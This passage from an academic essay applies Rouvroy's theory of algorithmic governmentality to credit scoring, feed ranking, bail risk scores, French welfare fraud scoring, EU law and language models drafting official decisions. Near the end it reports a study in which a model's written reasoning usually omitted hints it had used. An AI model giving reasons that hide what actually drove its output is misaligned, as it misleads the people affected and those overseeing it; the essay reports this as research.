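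Most of this concerns what applicants have done with borrowed money, so it fits Rouvroy's theory only partly. Her theory applies better to "alternative data", the industry's term for information from outside the usual credit files, such as rent payments, the flow of money through a bank account or traces left on a website. Berg and colleagues, in *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), studied more than 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay later. They used ten simple facts, including the type of device, the time of day and whether the customer typed their name in lower case. Given one customer who defaulted and one who paid, a score based on these facts ranked the defaulter as riskier 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the conventional credit score.

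This is data behaviourism, although some of the correlations have an obvious explanation, since people with expensive phones tend to have more money. Scores from one field are also used in others. Cevolini and Esposito point out that paying bills on time is an excellent predictor of careful driving, so a missed payment can count against someone seeking car insurance.

Refusing a loan combines the two operations that Rouvroy calls pre-emption. The bank treats the applicant as a defaulter, and it also makes the default impossible by never making the loan. As with the police lists, the forecast cannot be corrected, because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The refusal also denies the applicant a chance to repay a loan, which is the surest way to improve a credit score. Another bank may judge the applicant differently and lend to them, but this is less likely if every bank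 buys its scores from the same company.

A prediction can affect the outcome even when the applicant is accepted. A lender who expects a borrower to miss payments charges a higher interest rate. This raises the monthly payments, and some borrowers who could have managed the loan at a lower rate fall behind.

Few scholars have applied Rouvroy's concepts to credit in any detail. Rouvroy herself mentions it only briefly, as one of the purposes for which data brokers sell information about people who never deal with them. The best-known work on the subject draws on sociology and law instead. Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, building on the sociologist Max Weber, argued in 2013 that lenders' categories now shape people's chances in life much as class does. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whose article *The Scored Society* (2014) Rouvroy cites, want regulators to test scoring systems and individuals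 to have a real opportunity to challenge them. These legal remedies address opaque and inaccurate scores, but they would not satisfy someone who objected to accurate ones.

### Borrowers whom a finer score lets in

Finer scoring also lets lenders accept people they would otherwise refuse, a benefit that Rouvroy largely neglects. Suppose 1,000 people with no credit history apply for a loan, and 150 of them would default. The bank loses money if more than 10% of its borrowers default. It cannot tell these applicants apart, so it refuses them all, including the 850 who would have repaid. It then gains access to their rent and bank records, and a new model divides the applicants into 600 people with a 5% risk and 400 with a 30% risk. The bank now lends to the 600, of whom 570 repay. The number of people refused who would have repaid falls from 850 to 280.

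The older method in this example judged people by a group they belonged to, and more data let most of them avoid that. A defender of Rouvroy could answer that the remaining 280 are worse off in one respect, since the bank now has what looks like a reason to refuse them as individuals, and other banks may refuse them too. That is a real harm, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh 570 loans that people wanted and repaid.

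Upstart, an American lending platform, offers some evidence that this happens in practice. It considers applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results showing that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. Upstart ran the comparison itself, so the figures need some caution. The gains may also be uneven. Fuster and colleagues, in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), applied machine learning to data on American mortgages and found that black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the technology.

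### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance is also high-risk. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

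From that date, developers will have to manage the risks of such a system, check the quality of its data and design it so that people can oversee it. Banks and insurers will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that a European Commission method for such assessments, written for EU-funded AI researchers, singles out credit scoring and insurance pricing. Assessors rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels. They do not average across rights, so they cannot offset serious discrimination against a gain elsewhere.

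Car insurance is not on the high-risk list, although insurers have experimented most with behavioural data there. Coverage of life and health insurers is also less certain than the text suggests, because many of their pricing models are ordinary statistical regressions that may not count as AI. Hadjistyllis (2026) wrote in July, in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuarial association, that the Commission's guidelines, then in draft, would determine whether the Act covers such models.

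None of these rules would stop an insurer from charging the 100 people in the example 5,500 each if it had done the required checks. The Act does entitle people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and the EU Court ruled in SCHUFA that some credit scores are themselves automated decisions under data protection law. An applicant who receives an explanation can point out that the bank has recorded a debt they never owed, but they still cannot show that they would have repaid the loan.

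## Recommendations to consumers and to officials

An insurer or a bank makes its own decision about the person it has scored, but a recommendation leaves the decision to the consumer who sees it or the official who has to act on it. Rouvroy argues that both often have less choice than it seems, because consumers respond before they have thought and officials find it too hard to disagree.

### How a feed is ranked

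A recommender system orders items by how a user will probably respond to them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 relied on predictions of ten kinds of response, such as reposting a post, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In a simple version, the software multiplies each predicted chance by a weight that the company chose and adds the results. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A friend's holiday photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. A political insult with a 5% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply scores 0.85, so it appears first, even though nobody has asked the user whether they want to read insults.

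Rouvroy says that this kind of government affects people "at the level of reflex rather than at the level of reflexivity". She told the Green European Journal that digital signals move faster than human thought, so companies can reach people's impulses before they reflect. In the talk she published with Stiegler, she gives another example, saying that an online bookshop that recommends what similar customers bought gives readers a sense of belonging to a community whose members they have no way of meeting.

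In the same talk, she mentions that Amazon had patented a way to send out orders before customers had completed them. She takes this as an attempt to remove the delay in which people might still do something else. The patent, granted in December 2013, describes the more modest step of sending a parcel towards an area where somebody will probably want it and adding the full address on the way. The customer can still decline to buy. Faster delivery removes some of the time for second thoughts, but a patent is not evidence that Amazon ships goods this way.

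### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter users say they want the posts that its ranking selects. Their experiment suits Rouvroy's theory well, although they were not testing it. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown each of them, and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Participants read both sets in a random order and said of each post whether they wanted to see others like it.

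Participants rated the political posts chosen by Twitter's ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, but they rated its choices overall slightly higher, by 0.06. The ranking also selected posts that expressed more anger and more hostility to the reader's political opponents. In Twitter's own experiments, the ranking had made people spend longer on the site. If it exploited reflexes alone, people should have valued its choices less overall once they stopped to consider them. So Rouvroy's claim holds for political posts, which people engage with even though they say they do not want them, but much less for the feed as a whole.

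Reflection did not make people more open to others either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by what participants said they wanted, the feed became less angry, but largely because posts from political opponents dropped out. Attacks on those opponents remained about as common.

Some people also use recommendations deliberately. Karakayali, Kostem and Galip (2018), in *Recommendation Systems as Technologies of the Self*, found that many users of the music site last.fm went there to examine and change their taste as well as to find songs. "Technologies of the self" is Foucault's phrase for the practices by which people work on themselves. Rouvroy holds that algorithmic governmentality gives people no occasion to do this, and these listeners are a clear exception. It probably helps that last.fm shows members what they have played, so they can see much of the profile behind the recommendations.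 But Ávila Torres and Beer (2025) describe similar habits among music streaming users, who save songs and arrange playlists partly to manage what the service offers them, and learn when to let it choose.

Rouvroy's 2016 report for the Council of Europe recommends that sellers who adapt an offer to a customer's profile say so in a clearly visible notice. Since then, EU law has begun to require sellers to disclose when they have personalised a price automatically, and the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not use profiling.

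### Why an official might obey a recommendation

Rouvroy uses the term "prescriptive force" for the degree to which a system's output binds people. Part of this force comes from the system's design. For example, a car that will not start until everyone has fastened their seatbelt leaves the driver no choice. But she thinks a system that only gives advice can bind almost as tightly, because of how officials work and who gets the blame.

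In the Paris talk, Rouvroy gives the example of a judge who has a score for a prisoner's risk of reoffending. A judge who releases a prisoner against the score is held responsible if the prisoner commits another crime, but if the judge follows the score, the computer is blamed. The new crime may also be reported in the news, whereas a needless detention rarely attracts notice.

In the 2016 report, Rouvroy adds that disagreeing with a recommendation takes time and lowers an official's measured productivity. Officials who disagree must also justify themselves with arguments "at least as quantifiable" as the prediction, which rules out clemency. Eventually they may lose the ability to assess a case themselves. She expects officials to adopt most recommendations almost automatically and rarely ignore one, but gives no figures.

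### How often judges depart from the score

Economists, lawyers and statisticians have since evaluated the tools quantitatively. They were not testing Rouvroy's argument, but their results bear directly on it.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, comes closest to testing the part about blame. Judges in Kentucky already received a prediction of each defendant's risk before June 2011. From that month they also received a recommendation not to set money bail, but only for defendants below a certain score. The predictions stayed the same, so any change in the judges' behaviour should have come from the recommendation. Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, before and after the change, and found that lenient decisions rose by about 50% for defendants covered by the recommendation. She attributes this to the "reputational cover" it gave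 judges, since part of the blame for a bad outcome would now fall on the legislature that designed the policy.

This is good evidence for Rouvroy's mechanism, but here it made judges more lenient, while she had feared such systems would suppress leniency. The increase was only 10 to 15 percentage points, which implies that judges still set money bail for most of the defendants the recommendation covered. By 2016 more than half of the reform's initial effect had disappeared, The Intercept (2020) reported, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

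Judges in Virginia have used risk scores in sentencing since the early 2000s. The state wanted to divert low-risk offenders convicted of nonviolent crimes from jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just below the cut-off, whom the tool recommended for diversion, with almost identical offenders just above it. The recommendation reduced the likelihood of jail or prison by 6 percentage points and shortened sentences by about 23%. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people it covered, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

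Judges also kept showing leniency to young defendants. Youth raises the risk score because young people reoffend more, but courts traditionally treat it as a reason for a lighter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed it strictly.

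Randomised trials give the most direct measure of how a risk score affects decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to release people after arrest or require cash bail. Researchers calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score with a recommendation attached, for every case, but showed it to the judge only in a random selection. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it. Showing the recommendation removed less than a fifth of the disagreement and did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate.

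The same tool had a similar effect in Utah, where *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases. Judges who had not seen the tool's recommendation set cash bail where the tool would have favoured release in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% for judges who had seen it. Judges who had seen the recommendation still required cash from about seven in ten of the people the tool recommended releasing.

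Rouvroy's expectation that officials will mostly obey is therefore wrong for these judges. But judges are unusually independent, and nobody in Kentucky penalised them for departing from the score. Rouvroy says that a score's prescriptive force depends on management, so a caseworker with a daily quota and a supervisor may behave very differently. The police officers in Avon and Somerset who had to record every disagreement are closer to the caseworker's situation.

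Imai and colleagues also object to risk scores on grounds similar to Rouvroy's. A score predicts what will happen if the court does nothing, but not whether an intervention would help. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of rearrest, and cash bail would reduce it to 10% for one and leave it unchanged for the other. The court has a reason to set bail only for the first, even though their scores are the same. Imai and colleagues want the comparison to include what would happen under each decision. Officials would then have to ask about causes, which Rouvroy thinks they stop doing when they rely on correlations.

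### Scoring families who receive benefits

France's family-benefits fund, the CNAF, has used a risk score since the early 2010s to choose which households to investigate. Each month its software gives every household a score between 0 and 1, and inspectors concentrate on the highest. The score predicts overpayments, many of which result from mistakes in complicated declarations rather than fraud. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the code of older versions and published its analysis in 2023. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised a household's score.

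The score determines which families must show an official their bank statements, although an inspector can still conclude that a family has done nothing wrong. Judges see every defendant, whereas inspectors mostly see the households the software picks. In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argued that it discriminated against people in poverty and broke data protection law.

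A Dutch court had already ruled on a comparable system, SyRI, which combined records from many public bodies to identify residents who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not disclose the system's risk model. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. The state did not appeal.

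The French score illustrates what lawyers call indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage. In Rouvroy's own example, a region's employers have promoted fewer women and members of ethnic minorities and pushed more of them out early. A program trained on these records associates such people with less success at work, and a manager who wants to be objective follows its recommendations. The manager doesn't intend to discriminate, but the original discrimination now looks like a fact about the applicants.

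### Her remedies

Rouvroy concludes that letting people give their side of the story is too weak a protection, because their account will count for little against a result that looks objective. She wants anyone who makes a significant decision using automated processing to give reasons that take account of the person's specific circumstances and don't reduce them to a profile. A bank that refused a loan would have to explain why it refused that applicant, rather than say that people like them often default, and somebody would have to take responsibility for the explanation.

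Her second proposal is that those who use a system should have to prove that it does not discriminate when people suspect indirect discrimination or when the system is too opaque to check. EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination. Rouvroy would go further, because claimants often cannot obtain those facts.

Rouvroy also asks the law to protect two "meta-rights", the capacities people need to debate and challenge any other rule. One is the ability to disobey, which includes not doing what a profile predicts. The other is the ability to account for one's own actions and intentions in spite of the profile. A court could hardly enforce either as it stands, but they work better as a test for legislation. Lawmakers can ask whether a proposed system would still let people act against its predictions and explain themselves.

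Rouvroy has less faith in disclosing a system's logic. A program that learns from data may follow no reasoning that anyone could put into words, so a right to know its reasoning may be impossible to fulfil. Even if a company could explain the program, people would also need to know where the data came from, how they were recorded and what was removed in cleaning.

This claim is too strong for simpler systems. The Public Safety Assessment has nine inputs, all of them public, and critics of the French score based their case on its code. But she is right that knowing the formula does not give a person the reason for a decision. A mother who learns how much her rent raised her score knows how the software selected her, but not why that should justify searching her accounts.

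### What European courts have required

The EU's Court of Justice has moved part of the way towards her position. In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, a German credit agency had supplied a score to a bank, which then refused the applicant a loan. The agency argued that it had made no decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would have counted as the only decision-maker, even though only the agency could explain the score.

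The judges turned something very close to prescriptive force into a legal test. Applying it means asking how much an official's decision would have changed without the score, which researchers tried to measure in the bail trials. A recommendation that reduced a judge's disagreement with it by less than a fifth might well fail the test.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what people may learn about such decisions. An Austrian customer had been unable to get a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the company had to explain intelligibly which of the customer's data it had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company might say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that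 claim against the customer's rights.

Rouvroy would agree about the formula, but the Court asked for less than she does. The customer might be told, for example, that they would have passed with a longer credit history. Such an explanation covers only facts that the system already considers, and nobody would have to ask why the history was short. The AI Act's right to explanation is broader in one respect, because it applies even when a human made the final decision, but it does not clearly require reasons that go beyond the profile.

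In *The Ghost in the Legal Machine*, Harkens (2018) adopts Rouvroy's concepts but rejects her pessimism about criticism. He argues that law is a creative practice and that lawyers can challenge these systems from within. An advocate might even let the other side introduce algorithmic evidence in order to attack its accuracy at trial. Errors therefore matter a great deal to Harkens, whereas Rouvroy sets the question of accuracy aside. He cites a reoffending score used in Broward County, Florida. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the score wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants.

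The Dutch and Austrian cases support Harkens, since people won them using existing law. He acknowledges the danger that courts, which tend to follow precedent, may lock in a method once they have accepted it. His strategy also depends on exposing an error, so it would fail against an accurate score.

### Machines that write reasons

In the 2014 talk, Rouvroy says of algorithmic governmentality that "we are no longer in language", meaning that data replace testimony, confession and argument. Language models seem to be an obvious counterexample, because they can read a case file and draft a decision in ordinary prose.

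A language model converts the words it reads into numbers, and officials can use it for those numbers alone. Imai and colleagues used one this way to turn police officers' sworn accounts of Utah arrests into variables, so that they could compare similar cases. The loss of speech that Rouvroy describes, however, does not require software. Utah's judges made the first bail decisions in these cases from the file, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer, whether or not they had a risk score.

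A drafted decision is different because the person it concerns can read it, quote it and appeal against it. This addresses Rouvroy's complaint that the output of these systems cannot take the form of a narrative. But the text may not describe what produced the result. In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When their model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an applicant cannot tell from a decision letter whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

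Some evidence also supports Rouvroy's fear for clemency. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. Sympathy for the defendant affected the judges' decisions but hardly affected the model's, which depended on precedent. Many people would prefer the model's approach, but it leaves out the mercy that Virginia's judges continued to show young offenders.

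Language models create a further problem for Rouvroy's main remedy, which is for officials to give individual reasons. She wants this because giving reasons takes effort and makes somebody responsible. A model can write a page of reasons about a person's circumstances in seconds, whether for a refusal or an approval. Her remark that "the machine answers in your place", made about the people whom systems profile, would then apply to the official too. An official who disagrees with the model's draft also has to rewrite it, so the draft has more prescriptive force than a number.

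Whether people reach a decision before or after they consult a machine may therefore matter more than the quality of the text. In 2023 a Colombian judge used ChatGPT in a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs. The country's Constitutional Court reviewed the case the following year and found that the judge had not handed the decision to ChatGPT, because he had reached and reasoned it before consulting the tool.
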